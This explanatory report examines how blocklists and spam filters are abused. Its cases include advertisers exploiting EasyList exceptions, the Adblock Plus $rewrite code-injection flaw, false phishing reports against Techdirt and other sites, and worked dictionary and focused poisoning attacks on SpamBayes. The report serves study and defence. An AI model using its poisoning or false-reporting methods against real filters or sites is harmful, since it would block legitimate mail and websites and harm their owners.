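Advertisers had more success with the list's exceptions. In November 2010, EasyList's editors made an exception for shackvideo.com. The domain's registration lapsed in May 2016, and a website then used the name to deliver ads, which the exception let through. The editors usually cleared out dead entries every two or three months, and over nine years they removed 353 domains from the exceptions, but they did not remove this one until January 2017.

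Another exception failed because of one missing character. In January 2014 the editors added `@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`, which was meant for a video site. The rule has no `^` after "redtube.com", so it also matches longer domain names that begin with "redtube.com". It therefore matched ads on the news site jpost.com that came from an address beginning with "redtube.com.umamdmo.com", a subdomain of an unrelated domain, and ending with "/adframe.js". The editors discovered this almost three years later, in November 2016.

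In both of these cases the advertisers exploited an existing entry, which is evasion. A third tactic is closer to poisoning. Some websites detect ad blockers by placing a decoy ad on the page and checking whether it loads. The editors can defeat this test by adding an exception that lets the decoy through. According to Alrizah and colleagues, some ad networks spread decoys across so many websites that the editors couldn't find them all and resorted to an exception that applied everywhere. The networks could then deliver real ads under the decoy's name.

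If a network planted decoys to obtain the exception, it corrupted the list without filing a report, as in the attack on Autograph. The researchers describe the tactic as deliberate, but their main evidence is the history of the list, which records the editors' actions rather than the networks' intent.

Some website owners caused wrongful blocks on their own pages by tying ads to legitimate content, so that anyone who blocked the ads lost the content too. Visitors may well blame the ad blocker, and so may an editor who receives the complaint.

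### The $rewrite option

In July 2018, the developers of Adblock Plus added an option, `$rewrite`, that let rule authors do more than show or hide content. Security Affairs' 2019 report about code injection concerned this option. A rule that used it sent a request to another address instead of blocking it. The option was meant for ads that play before a video. If a video player won't start until it has received the ad, blocking the request isn't enough, but a rule could give the player something else. Two other ad blockers, AdBlock and uBlock (a separate product from uBlock Origin), soon adopted the option.

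The developers knew that it was risky and restricted it. The new address had to be on the same site as the old one, and the option didn't work on requests for scripts or embedded pages. The security researcher Armin Sebastian disclosed a way round both restrictions in armin.dev's *Adblock Plus filter lists may execute arbitrary code in web pages* (2019). Three conditions had to hold for a website to be vulnerable:

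- The site downloads program code in the way it would download ordinary data, and then runs it. The browser doesn't class such a request as a request for a script, so the restriction on scripts doesn't apply.
- The site doesn't check where the code finally came from.
- The site has an address that forwards visitors to other websites, or it hosts files that users have uploaded. A rule can then send the request to an address on the same site, as the restriction demands, and still end up with the attacker's code.

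Google Maps met all three conditions. Sebastian's demonstration made a harmless message appear there, and Gmail and Google Images were also vulnerable. A real attacker could have stolen passwords and login cookies, according to PortSwigger's *Attackers could put arbitrary code into web pages, researcher warns*. Sebastian had reported the problem to Google, which closed the report because it considered only the ad blockers to be at fault.

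An attack of this kind might leave no trace for investigators to find in the public list. A list's operator sets how soon ad blockers fetch the next copy, so the operator could send out a malicious version that expires quickly and then replace it with a clean one. The operator could also send the malicious version only to certain internet addresses, such as those of one company, and the normal list to everyone else.

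Adblock Plus responded within hours of learning about the problem, in *Potential vulnerability through the URL rewrite filter option* (Dornheim, 2019). The company considered an attack very unlikely because it vets everyone who writes the lists it turns on by default and regularly reviews those lists. It had already confirmed that there was no abuse of the option in any common list. It nevertheless decided to remove the option, and all three ad blockers had released corrected versions by 29 April 2019. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 in its vulnerability database.

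Nobody has produced evidence of an attack, and vetting is a real obstacle because an attacker needs control of a list that people use. But vetting an author doesn't protect users from someone who steals the author's account or breaks into the server that distributes the list. Regular examination would probably miss a version that existed for an hour and was sent to only one company, so the company could have missed one too when it gave its assurance that no common list had abused the option. Sebastian's warning and the company's reply can both be right, because Sebastian was describing what an attacker could do and the company was addressing how likely it was that anybody had done it.

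The company kept a limited form of rewriting. When a reader commented that a Chinese version of EasyList needed rewriting for video ads, Dornheim answered that rules could still redirect requests to resources inside the ad blocker. This keeps most of the benefit at little risk, because the ad blocker's developers choose the replacements and list authors can only pick from them.

The developer of uBlock Origin had refused to add `$rewrite`, citing security and performance. But according to back2themoon's (2025) forum post *uBlock Origin Legacy (uBO) security concerns*, tests made public in late 2021 showed that attackers could misuse uBlock Origin too, through a malicious or hijacked list, and the program's developers fixed the problem in version 1.39.0.

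### Reserving powerful rules for trusted lists

Ad blockers still need rules that do more than block, mainly to defeat scripts that detect ad blockers. These rules use scriptlets, small functions that come with the ad blocker and change how a page behaves. A rule names a scriptlet and supplies the details, such as which part of the page to change. Some scriptlets are powerful. AdGuard's `trusted-click-element`, for example, clicks on things for the user. It could dismiss a cookie notice, but a malicious rule might use it to press a button the user never meant to press.

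AdGuard therefore accepts rules with its most powerful scriptlets from only three sources: its own team's lists, outside lists the user has explicitly installed as trusted, and rules the user has entered. uBlock Origin is stricter. Participants in the forum thread *µBlock, a lean and fast blocker* quote its developer as saying that by default it trusts only its own lists. EasyList is enabled by default in uBlock Origin, but its editors can't use the powerful scriptlets there unless the user changes a setting.

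uBlock Origin treats even rules that users enter themselves as untrusted, presumably because many people copy such rules from strangers on the internet. The version that introduced this policy also added a warning against filters from untrusted sources. The policy is slightly inconvenient for experienced users, but it protects others from rules that somebody has talked them into pasting.

This kind of trust depends on correct software and sensible users. One participant in the thread suggested a setting that would extend trust to EasyList, AdGuard's lists and a German list, which would remove most of the protection. In November 2025 the developers of uBlock Origin fixed a bug that had given trust to outside lists when users customised the setting.

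The restrictions also prevent only some of the harm a list can do. An untrusted list can still block a legitimate site or hide half a page. uBlock Origin also exempts all exceptions from the trust requirement, so any list can switch off a scriptlet on a page that it breaks. But a poisoned list could use the same exemption to cancel a trusted list's rule, leaving users without that rule's protection.

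### What Manifest V3 changed

The biggest recent change came from Google's Manifest V3, the current rules for what Chrome extensions may do. Under the old rules, Manifest V2, an ad blocker could inspect each request itself and download new lists at any time. Under Manifest V3, it gives Chrome rules in a fixed format, and Chrome applies them. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the company switched off Manifest V2 extensions for all users of current versions of Chrome in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store on 31 August 2026. People with Chrome 138 or earlier can keep an old extension but will never receive another update to it, so they would not get a fix for any new flaw like `$rewrite`.

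Most of an ad blocker's rules now come inside the extension, and new versions normally have to pass a review by Google's store. But Google lets the extension add some rules while it is running, and lets the developer skip the review for changes that involve only "safe" rules, which block a request, allow it or move it to an encrypted connection.

| Change to the rules | Store review | Maximum number of rules |
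|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules, safe kinds only | The developer can skip it, and the change is usually live within minutes | Up to 330,000 built-in rules of all kinds, if the user has no other blocker |
| Built-in rules that redirect or otherwise alter requests | Required | Part of the same total |
| Safe rules added while the extension runs | None | 30,000 |
| Other rules added while the extension runs | None | 5,000 |

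Google says it set the lower limit because of the risk of phishing and data theft. An unreviewed redirect rule could, for example, send shoppers through links that earn someone a commission. Google says the limit encourages developers to use such rules sparingly and makes abuse easier to detect. The limit inconveniences few developers, because by AdGuard's count 98% to 99% of its rules are of the safe kinds. But an attack like Sebastian's needs only one rule, so a limit of 5,000 can't prevent it. The ban on downloading code from outside the extension is probably a greater obstacle.

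Google classifies a rule as "safe" by what it can do to a request, not by whether it is correct. Nearly all the faulty EasyList rules that blocked legitimate requests would have counted as safe, as would the exceptions that advertisers exploited. A developer who follows Google's *Skip review for eligible changes* can publish either kind of mistake to every user within minutes. Full review might also miss these mistakes, because a reviewer would have to test thousands of rules on the websites they affect.

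The new system makes one part of Sebastian's scenario harder, because the lists built into an extension come from Google's store with the rest of the extension. The operator of a list can no longer send a special version to one company's addresses. Each change also leaves a numbered version that investigators could examine later. This doesn't apply to lists that users add themselves by URL. AdGuard says its extension still updates those directly, so their operators could still swap one version for another.

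Ad-blocking developers had warned Google in *Feedback from the ad blocking community on the proposed changes* that lists change daily or even hourly, and that releasing a new version of the extension each time isn't feasible. AdGuard later counted more than 2,600 changes a week to popular lists. It also complained in *What happened to Custom filters and Quick Fixes filter* that a correction could take days to reach users, who had to put up with a broken website in the meantime.

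AdGuard had tried to avoid the delay with a small list called Quick Fixes, which the extension downloaded directly. Google's store rejected the extension five times, several of them because of those downloads. The fifth rejection was about scriptlets, because a rule could supply them with details from outside. AdGuard removed Quick Fixes and temporarily withdrew the option to add other people's lists. Quick Fixes has since returned, using the rules that an extension may add while running. Users can also add other people's lists again, but AdGuard requires them to switch on Chrome's developer mode, which may put off the people most likely to install a malicious list by accident.

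A user's choice of browser now affects how quickly they receive changes to EasyList. uBlock Origin has left Chrome's store but continues on Firefox, where it still downloads lists directly. Chrome users can install uBO Lite, a reduced version that meets the requirements of Manifest V3. Microsoft plans to finish moving Edge's ordinary users to Manifest V3 by the end of 2026. According to release notes from September 2025, a new version of uBO Lite included updated filter lists, and store reviews would delay it. If an EasyList editor makes a bad change, uBO Lite users will probably receive it later than Firefox users, and may avoid it altogether if another editor notices in time. Otherwise, they will also wait longer for the correction.

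## Phishing and threat lists: false reports against legitimate websites

Like EasyList's editors, the companies and volunteers who run phishing lists take reports from strangers, but they are under more pressure to act quickly because a real scam can claim more victims while a report is pending. A mistake also harms the site more, since its visitors see a warning that they are about to deal with criminals. In late 2024, a one-sentence report that nobody read was enough to put such a warning on the technology news site Techdirt.

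### From a report to a warning

Google builds its Safe Browsing list from automatic detection and user feedback. Google's *Reporting Incorrect Data* links to two public forms, one for phishing pages the list has missed and one for pages that shouldn't be on it. According to Brave's *Safe Browsing*, Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Brave all use this list, while Edge uses a similar one from Microsoft. A wrong entry therefore produces warnings in several browsers. In October 2025, Google marked every website under immich.cloud as dangerous. The domain belongs to Immich, an open-source photo project. Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, wrote that nobody on the Immich team really understood how Safe Browsing worked. The warning seems to have been an automatic error, but a false report that Google accepted would look the same to the site's owner.

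When a browser looks up the address of a listed site, a DNS filter answers that no such name exists, so the browser never reaches the site. Quad9, a public DNS filter, draws on at least 18 suppliers of threat data, according to *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022). Quad9's users may conclude that a wrongly listed site is down rather than blocked.

Makers of cryptocurrency wallets, the apps for holding digital money, run similar checks because a fake site can empty a wallet once its owner approves the wrong request. MetaMask's *'Deceptive site ahead' when trying to connect to a site* describes the warning its users see. Outsiders propose many of the entries on MetaMask's open list, and a reviewer checks each proposal before it is added. Some of these contributors use bots, and MetaMask has made several of the bots' developers reviewers to speed up approvals. These developers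 lose their reviewer role after a third false positive.

Other companies collect reports and pass them on. PhishFort takes reports from its clients and the public, and its analysts flag any site that targets a legitimate project "in any way". PhishFort then sends the entry to more than 25 partners, which it says include Google, Edge, Cloudflare and MetaMask. It adds a site when it starts to act on a report, so the warning can appear before anyone has agreed to take the site down. ChainPatrol, a competitor, says that more than 20 wallets use its list and that Coinbase fetches it every 15 minutes.

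### Why corrections lag behind errors

PhishDestroy, a volunteer project that tracks phishing and cryptocurrency scams, accepts reports by email and through a Telegram bot, and imports entries from at least 13 community sources, including PhishTank and OpenPhish. It sends the sites it confirms to more than 50 security vendors and publishes its own list in formats for ad blockers, firewalls and DNS filters.

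PhishDestroy also gives each domain a public risk score out of 100. A domain gets 30 points for being online, 20 if community feeds list it and 10 more if at least two independent feeds do. The other 40 depend on PhishDestroy's own curated list. An innocent, working website that two feeds have wrongly listed would therefore score 60, half of it for being online, before anyone had looked at the site.

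The extra 10 points count repetition as corroboration, as did the phishing filter that imported five feeds. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2024) compared the website scanners whose verdicts VirusTotal collects. They found that the scanners often disagree, but that some are correlated and some lag behind others, which may mean that some copy others.

PhishDestroy reports a new entry to the vendors itself, but if it later clears the domain, the owner has to contact each vendor that still blocks it. According to VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts*, VirusTotal can't change a scanner's verdict for the owner, and because it stores some results, a warning may remain visible there after the vendor has withdrawn it.

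The owner may not know which list is responsible. In a 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, *Safari shows "Fraudulent Website Warning" for clean domain*, the owner of a travel site said that Safari was still warning visitors more than a week after the major security databases had cleared the site. The owner had removed the advertising network that caused the original warning. In *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain*, another owner traced Safari's warnings to lists from Google, the Chinese company Tencent and Apple itself.

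Copies of a list can also go out of date when the original moves. PhishDestroy says that GitHub blocked its account on 7 October 2026, for reasons it didn't know, and that it moved its lists to GitLab. Software that still checks the old address has presumably stopped receiving changes, including removals. A site that PhishDestroy has cleared since then could stay blocked for users of that software until they notice.

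### The report against Techdirt

On the Friday after Thanksgiving, Mike Masnick of Techdirt found an email from a reader who had tried to open the site and seen a phishing warning from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites. A few days earlier, the security company Palo Alto Networks had told Masnick that it was rejecting his request to reclassify Techdirt from "computer and internet info" to phishing, though he had made no such request. Masnick wrote on Techdirt that somebody was evidently going from one security company to the next.

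Cloudflare corrected the entry within hours and apologised. It explained that its staff had processed a batch of phishing reports together while working through a backlog. The report about Techdirt read "There is malware that they spread to their visitors", and Cloudflare told Masnick that the report was obviously bogus but that no human had read it.

Palo Alto Networks' refusal shows that a company can catch a false report like this, but it didn't protect Techdirt, because the attacker needed only one company to accept the report. Suppose each company wrongly accepts one false report in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who sends the same false report to 50 companies then has about a 40% chance that at least one accepts it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Companies that rejected the report can still end up listing the site if they copy the entry from one that accepted it.

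Masnick was forgiving of such teams, arguing that nearly all the reports they handle concern real spam and scams. If people examined every report, he wrote, the backlog would grow and more scams would stay online for longer, and a reviewer tired from handling hundreds of reports might have missed the false one anyway. Techdirt's own spam filter catches about 2,000 comments on most days, and he reasoned that it must sometimes catch an innocent one that he never sees. He concluded that a law requiring human review wouldn't help, and that lawmakers should assume some people will abuse any system for taking material down.

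His argument is strong against fully investigating every report, since 1,000 reports at two minutes each would take one person more than 33 hours. It is weaker against a quick look, which by Cloudflare's own description would have been enough here. The reports were also already in a backlog. If the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, as Google says, many of the sites in that batch were probably already gone, and a little more delay would have mattered only for longer-lasting scams.

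Some of Techdirt's readers thought that better sorting would avoid the dilemma. One proposed tracking how often each person's past reports had proved correct and handling reports from reliable people first. Another replied that an attacker could build a good record by reporting real phishing from an ordinary inbox, or could buy or hijack an account that already had one. Most people who report something to Cloudflare may also be first-time reporters with no record to check.

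Another suggestion was to require human review before blocking long-established sites. This rule would have protected Techdirt, which had been online for 27 years, and few scam sites are that old. However, criminals do break into old sites, and some show reviewers a harmless page, so a human reviewer can still miss a scam.

### A government login page on PhishDestroy's list

*Reputational Denial of Service*, published in January 2026 by the US government contractor TCG, describes a listing that may have involved no attacker. The security chief of one of TCG's clients received an abuse report from PhishDestroy. It called the client's website a wallet drainer (a site that empties visitors' cryptocurrency wallets) and demanded that the domain be suspended at once. As evidence, it linked to a scan by urlscan.io, a service that visits a web page and records what appears there.

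TCG's staff checked urlscan.io and treated the accusation as credible because the service had a good reputation. They looked for signs that someone was forging the client's email, then searched the site's code for anything malicious, and found neither. They opened the urlscan.io scan only after that, and it showed an ordinary government login page. TCG appealed and asked for real evidence. Within 90 minutes, an automatic system approved the appeal and removed the site from the list without explanation.

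TCG says that two security tools, Wallet Guard and Honeybadger, used the list directly, and that it was also available in AdGuard and in Pi-hole, a filter for home networks. Anyone relying on them could have found the agency's site blocked. TCG doesn't say how many people were affected or how long the entry stayed on the list.

This is one party's account of an error. TCG guesses that a bot or a malicious submission caused the error, but it offers no evidence for either, and PhishDestroy never told TCG the reason. The scan alone doesn't prove the site was safe, because a real phishing site can show a harmless page to a scanner. TCG's own checks make a hidden wallet drainer unlikely, and the quick approval suggests that PhishDestroy had no evidence to contradict them.

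PhishDestroy says that detection is automatic but that a person reviews every takedown request before it goes out. That is hard to reconcile with a request whose evidence was a picture of a government login page. It also claims a false positive rate below 0.01%. If that is the share of wrong entries among the 223,000 phishing domains it has tracked, no more than 22 should be wrong. PhishDestroy doesn't say how it calculated the rate. A count based on successful appeals would miss every owner who never found out about the listing.

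PhishDestroy's *False Positive Appeal* stresses that the project doesn't ban domains itself. Lewis and Sergeant similarly described an email blocklist as an opinion that others choose to act on. This defence is weaker for PhishDestroy, which sends its opinion to more than 50 vendors and asks registrars to suspend domains.

By October 2026 PhishDestroy had sped up some appeals by automatically clearing a domain within minutes if no scanner currently flags it and it appears in Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites. This would clear a site like Techdirt, but it could also clear a popular site that criminals have just broken into, if the scanners haven't detected the break-in yet.

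### The demand to block archive.today

Some false accusations contain a good deal of truth. CyberInsider reported that in late October 2025 a French group called the Web Abuse Association Defense demanded that AdGuard use its DNS filter to block archive.today, a site where anyone can save a copy of a web page. The group said that archive.today held child sexual abuse material and had refused since 2023 to remove it. AdGuard's *Behind the complaints* describes follow-up messages that amounted to threats, and legal advice that a French law might oblige the company to act.

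AdGuard blocked the site for a time. In the forum thread *Adguard DNS is blocking archive.today due to legal requests from the EU*, a participant quoted AdGuard's chief technology officer as saying that the site had refused to remove the material when notified. AdGuard then asked archive.today about the accusation. Archive.today replied within hours that it would delete the material and that nobody had told it about those pages before. AdGuard confirmed the deletion.

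So the illegal material existed, but AdGuard came to doubt the group's account of the refusal. The group had registered only in early 2025, and the official records it had supplied as proof dated from August 2025, although its account began in 2023. Archive.today also shared a similar complaint that seemed to come from a real lawyer. Somebody had registered a domain containing the lawyer's surname, used it to email the complaint and pointed it at the lawyer's real website.

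This is AdGuard's side of a dispute, and the company acknowledges that its evidence does not prove who was behind the complaints or what they wanted. AdGuard said it would go to the French police. Knowingly making a false report of this kind is punishable in France by a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. That should deter people who can be found, but AdGuard says a person can register an association in France online without proving their identity.

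The case does not show that archive.today is harmless. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Archive Today allegedly leads bizarre DDoS campaign against security blogger* reported an accusation that the site was behind an attack on a blogger's website. AdGuard could check the specific claim about the refusal with one email, so it didn't have to judge whether the site was harmless overall. An email would not settle most phishing reports, because a criminal would deny everything and use the time to rob more people.

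### Requiring ten scanners to agree

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried to automate most decisions about which domains to block. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded it in March 2020 to collect evidence of scams that exploited the pandemic, and within three months it had more than 4,000 members. Volunteers checked submissions by hand at first. In April the organisers switched to an automatic check of each domain on VirusTotal. The system added a domain to the blocklist if at least ten scanners flagged it, dropped domains with fewer than four flags, and left the rest for volunteers to review.

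A rule like this would have stopped the report against Techdirt unless many scanners had already wrongly flagged the site. To check how well the rule worked in general, Bouwman and colleagues opened 250 newly listed sites within four hours of listing and judged three, about 1%, to be legitimate. On a pandemic-themed list from the company DomainTools, the figure was 13%.

The 1% figure needs some care because 71% of the coalition's sites were already unreachable, and others were empty or redirected visitors. The researchers could classify only 29 of the 250 sites as abusive or legitimate, and the three legitimate ones make up about 10% of those 29. The sample is too small to favor either figure, and many of the unreachable sites had probably been real scams. The agreement of so many scanners is better evidence that errors were rare. Some did occur, and owners of wrongly listed domains joined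 the coalition's chat to ask for removal.

The drawback was that the coalition discarded most of its members' submissions. Only 5.14% of the domains they submitted through its main sharing group reached the blocklist, and these made up 1.23% of the list. Nearly everything else came from security companies. VirusTotal had 84 scanners for domains, but only 23 of them recognised more than 5% of the list, so ten flags meant that almost half of the useful scanners had already detected the site. Volunteers were therefore least likely to get a scam listed when they were the first to discover it.

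The list also drifted away from the pandemic. Before the switch, up to 73% of its domains contained a pandemic-related keyword. Over the whole period to July 2020, only 2.6% did, fewer than contained "whatsapp" (2.8%). Bouwman and colleagues blame the ten-scanner rule and automatic submissions of general phishing data. This was a loss because the list was most useful on its original subject. Browser warnings and domain takedowns had preceded the listing for 58.4% of all entries, but for only 25.1% of those about the pandemic.

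The organisers tried to fix this by lowering the threshold for companies they trusted and, in June, introducing a bot that let any member judge a submission. The bot would have allowed new scams onto the list sooner, but it didn't require a second member to agree, so a hostile member could have approved a false report. By then most members had stopped taking part, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bot would have worked.

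Quad9 began blocking almost everything on this list on 6 May 2020, so any mistake from then on would have affected Quad9's users as well. In mid-May, AegisLab WebGuard, one of VirusTotal's scanners, suddenly began to recognise many more of the listed domains. Bouwman and colleagues suspect that it had started to import the coalition's list. If so, the coalition was partly checking its list against a copy of itself. This could make an existing mistake look better supported than it was, although it couldn't get a new domain listed.

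### The sites that popularity doesn't protect

Many operators guard against errors with an allowlist of popular sites. *Building a Resilient Domain Whitelist to Enhance Phishing Blocklist Accuracy*, by Bayer, Maroofi and colleagues, proposes an allowlist for phishing blocklists because both community reports and automatic detection sometimes produce false positives. An allowlist of popular sites works well for the sites on it, but most wrongly blocked sites are less well known.

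*Indicator of Benignity*, a study by Liu, Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined complaints to a large security vendor about wrongly blocked domains. The paper doesn't name the vendor, but three of its five authors work at Palo Alto Networks, the company that turned down the request about Techdirt. More than 65,000 organisations use the vendor's data in their firewalls. Users filed 123,491 complaints between 2019 and 2024, and the vendor's researchers investigated each one by hand and accepted 98% of them.

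Some of these detections were correct when the vendor made them. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses that had been hacked, and the owners had cleaned them up before anyone complained. The study also includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. It covers detection errors, mostly by the vendor's own systems, so it doesn't measure how often false reports succeed, though it does show what sort of site would stay blocked after a successful one.

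Liu and colleagues compared the domains with daily copies of four public rankings of popular websites, going back to 2019. Only about 38% of the domains had appeared on any ranking on any day. The benefit of adding the rankings to an allowlist would be smaller still, because some popular domains, such as the website builder weebly.com, host pages for anyone who signs up, and allowing the whole domain would let phishing pages through. Extending the rankings wouldn't help much, because about half of the domains ranked below five million, and lists of only a million sites already include malicious ones.

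The 38% figure describes the errors that remained after the vendor applied its own allowlist, which included popular sites. Such lists may prevent many other errors from reaching users, but an attacker would do best to target a site they omit.

Complaints about those sites also take the longest to arrive. Only about 10% of the complaints came within a week of the listing, and half took more than 120 days. For 97.7% of the domains, only one user ever complained, so a vendor that waited for a second complaint before investigating would leave nearly all of these errors uncorrected.

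Criminals could also exploit complaints by asking the vendor to unblock a real phishing site. Liu and colleagues think this is rare because most complaints come from the security staff of the vendor's customers, but a public form would not have that assurance. Even these staff sent 38.4% of their complaints without a comment, and some argued that a site must be safe because it was empty or led to Google, although phishing sites commonly use either tactic to hide from inspection.

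The researchers built IOBHunter, a tool that uses a language model to search the web for pages connecting a blocked domain with a legitimate organisation. It then checks whether those pages are trustworthy by following links of ownership and endorsement back to a government website. A criminal can easily create a page praising a phishing site, but would find it much harder to get a government to vouch for it. In a two-month trial, the tool found trusted evidence of legitimacy for 6,571 blocked domains. The vendor's researchers confirmed that 4,338 of them had been blocked by mistake and that another 2,051 were hacked legitimate sites. Only six of the 4,338 were in Tranco's top million.

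The evidence was wrong in 182 cases, mainly because the language model had invented it. The more serious limit was that the search produced no usable result for 98.5% of the roughly 1.07 million domains the tool examined. Many of those were surely malicious, but a small business's new website would look much the same.

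## Spam filters trained on users' mail: SpamBayes and Gmail

A spam filter trained on its users' mail blocks messages based on many small numbers calculated from thousands of earlier messages. The owner of a wrongly listed website can ask someone to delete the entry, but this kind of filter may have no such entry. Anyone who supplies enough of the earlier messages can shift the numbers. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues did this in experiments on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Ten years later, Google reported that spammers had been trying something similar on Gmail.

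### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. It splits each message into words and gives every word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam. Because the formula counts messages, repeating a word fifty times in one email has no more effect than using it once.

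Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "tender" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its score is 2/(2 + 20), or 0.09. An attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing "tender", and the filter learns them as spam. N_S(w) rises to 103 and N_S to 5,101, so the new score is

(5,000 × 103) / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20) ≈ 0.83.

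The word "meeting" is more common. It appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, so its score also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 attack messages raise it only to 0.23. The attack triples the spam count for "meeting" but multiplies the count for "tender" by more than fifty. The scores of rare words change most because the filter has little other evidence about them. This helps an attacker who wants to block a particular email, since the words that distinguish it, such as the names of a company and its products, are usually rare in other mail.

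The raw score is unreliable when a word has appeared only once or twice, so SpamBayes smooths it by mixing in a prior belief, x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the prior counts. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen in a single spam message scores 0.75 instead of 1. Smoothing limits the effect of one email, but it does little against an attacker who sends 101. With the same settings, those emails would raise the score of a previously unseen word from 0.5 to over 0.99.

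### From words to a verdict

To judge a new email, SpamBayes picks up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines the scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence. If n words count, the filter calculates

A = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w)),

where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. It calculates B in the same way, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). A is close to 1 when the words look like spam and B is close to 1 when they look legitimate. The message's score is (1 + A − B)/2. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

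If ten words count toward a legitimate email's score and each has a score of 0.09, the email scores almost 0 and reaches the inbox. If an attack raises all ten words to 0.83, as it did with "tender", the email scores 0.99 and SpamBayes classifies it as spam. If all ten are common words that rise only to 0.23, the email scores 0.04 and still reaches the inbox. With five words at 0.83 and five at 0.23, the email scores 0.62 and SpamBayes labels it "unsure".

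Some email programs move messages classified as unsure to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam verdict, because the user either overlooks the message or has to sort the mail by hand.

The attacker's emails are clean-label examples, correctly marked as spam. They do harm because the filter treats every word in a spam message as evidence of spam, including words copied from legitimate mail.

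Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and limited the attacker to emails that the filter would always learn as spam. They had in mind an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the email its staff receive. A filter that is retrained only on the emails it misclassifies is harder to poison, but an attacker might still succeed by writing poisoned messages that the current filter lets through.

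### Why poisoning had seemed impractical

Before 2008, there was good reason to think that poisoning wouldn't matter much. Paul Graham, a pioneer of Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that a spammer would need words unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and had no way to find these out. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published experiments and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He also noticed that companies selling other types of filter said that poisoning worked, while a company selling Bayesian filters said that it had little effect.

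Graham-Cumming then tried his own attack, feeding a filter spam messages that each contained one invented eight-letter word. These raised the total spam count without raising the count for any real spam word, so those words' scores gradually fell. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages past the filter.

Most of this research was about getting spam delivered. Graham's objection is much weaker when the aim is to block legitimate mail, because an attacker who doesn't know which words the victim uses can send all of them. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd that gave an early hint of this. When they added common English words to spam, the share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

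Graham-Cumming recommended retraining filters regularly, which had worked well against the attacks known at the time. But in the 2008 experiments, retraining also let the poisoned messages into the filter.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues worked out that an attacker who wants SpamBayes to block as much legitimate mail as possible should fill the attack email with every word the victim might receive. This is because adding one word to the attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it.

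The researchers approximated this with two word lists: the 98,568-word English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old system of internet discussion groups. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. They then added the attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on messages it hadn't seen. They repeated this procedure ten times with different divisions of the data.

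The Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack messages made up 1% of the training set. It did more damage than the Aspell version because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. In a simulation of the ideal attack, the filter soon labelled all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks barely changed how the filter treated real spam, but Nelson and colleagues judged that with 1% of the training set poisoned, most users would be better off without the filter.

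The attack was less stealthy than the 1% figure suggests. According to the paper, at 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. Even at 101 messages, the attack would have contained roughly three times as many words as all the other mail. Each attack email was as long as a novel, and a mail server could easily exclude messages of that size from training. The attacker could split the word list across ten shorter emails, but would then need about ten times as many emails for each word to appear equally often.

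### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to stop one particular email needs only words that are likely to appear in it, not a whole dictionary. A contractor could use this attack to hide a rival's bid. It would be less conspicuous than using a dictionary because the victim's other mail would arrive as usual, and missing one bid would give the victim no reason to suspect the filter.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using a filter trained on 5,000 messages. They sent 300 attack emails for each target and varied how many of the target's words the attacker guessed. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. In a separate test with half of the words guessed, 100 attack emails changed the classification in 32%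 of cases.

The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the attacker needed a larger share of the training messages than in the dictionary attack, but far fewer words.

The attacker needs to guess only some of the words, because the spam scores of guessed words rise a lot, while those of missed words barely fall. In the earlier example, the score of a word like "tender" would drop from 0.091 to 0.089 if the attacker missed it.

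An attacker can more easily guess the words in an email that follows a public template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to make the spam filter Bogofilter block messages from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters the passwords they need to vote. Bogofilter's learning method is similar to SpamBayes's. Each of their 50 attack emails alternated words from Helios's templates with words typical of spam, and was 115 words long, about the length of a real Helios message.

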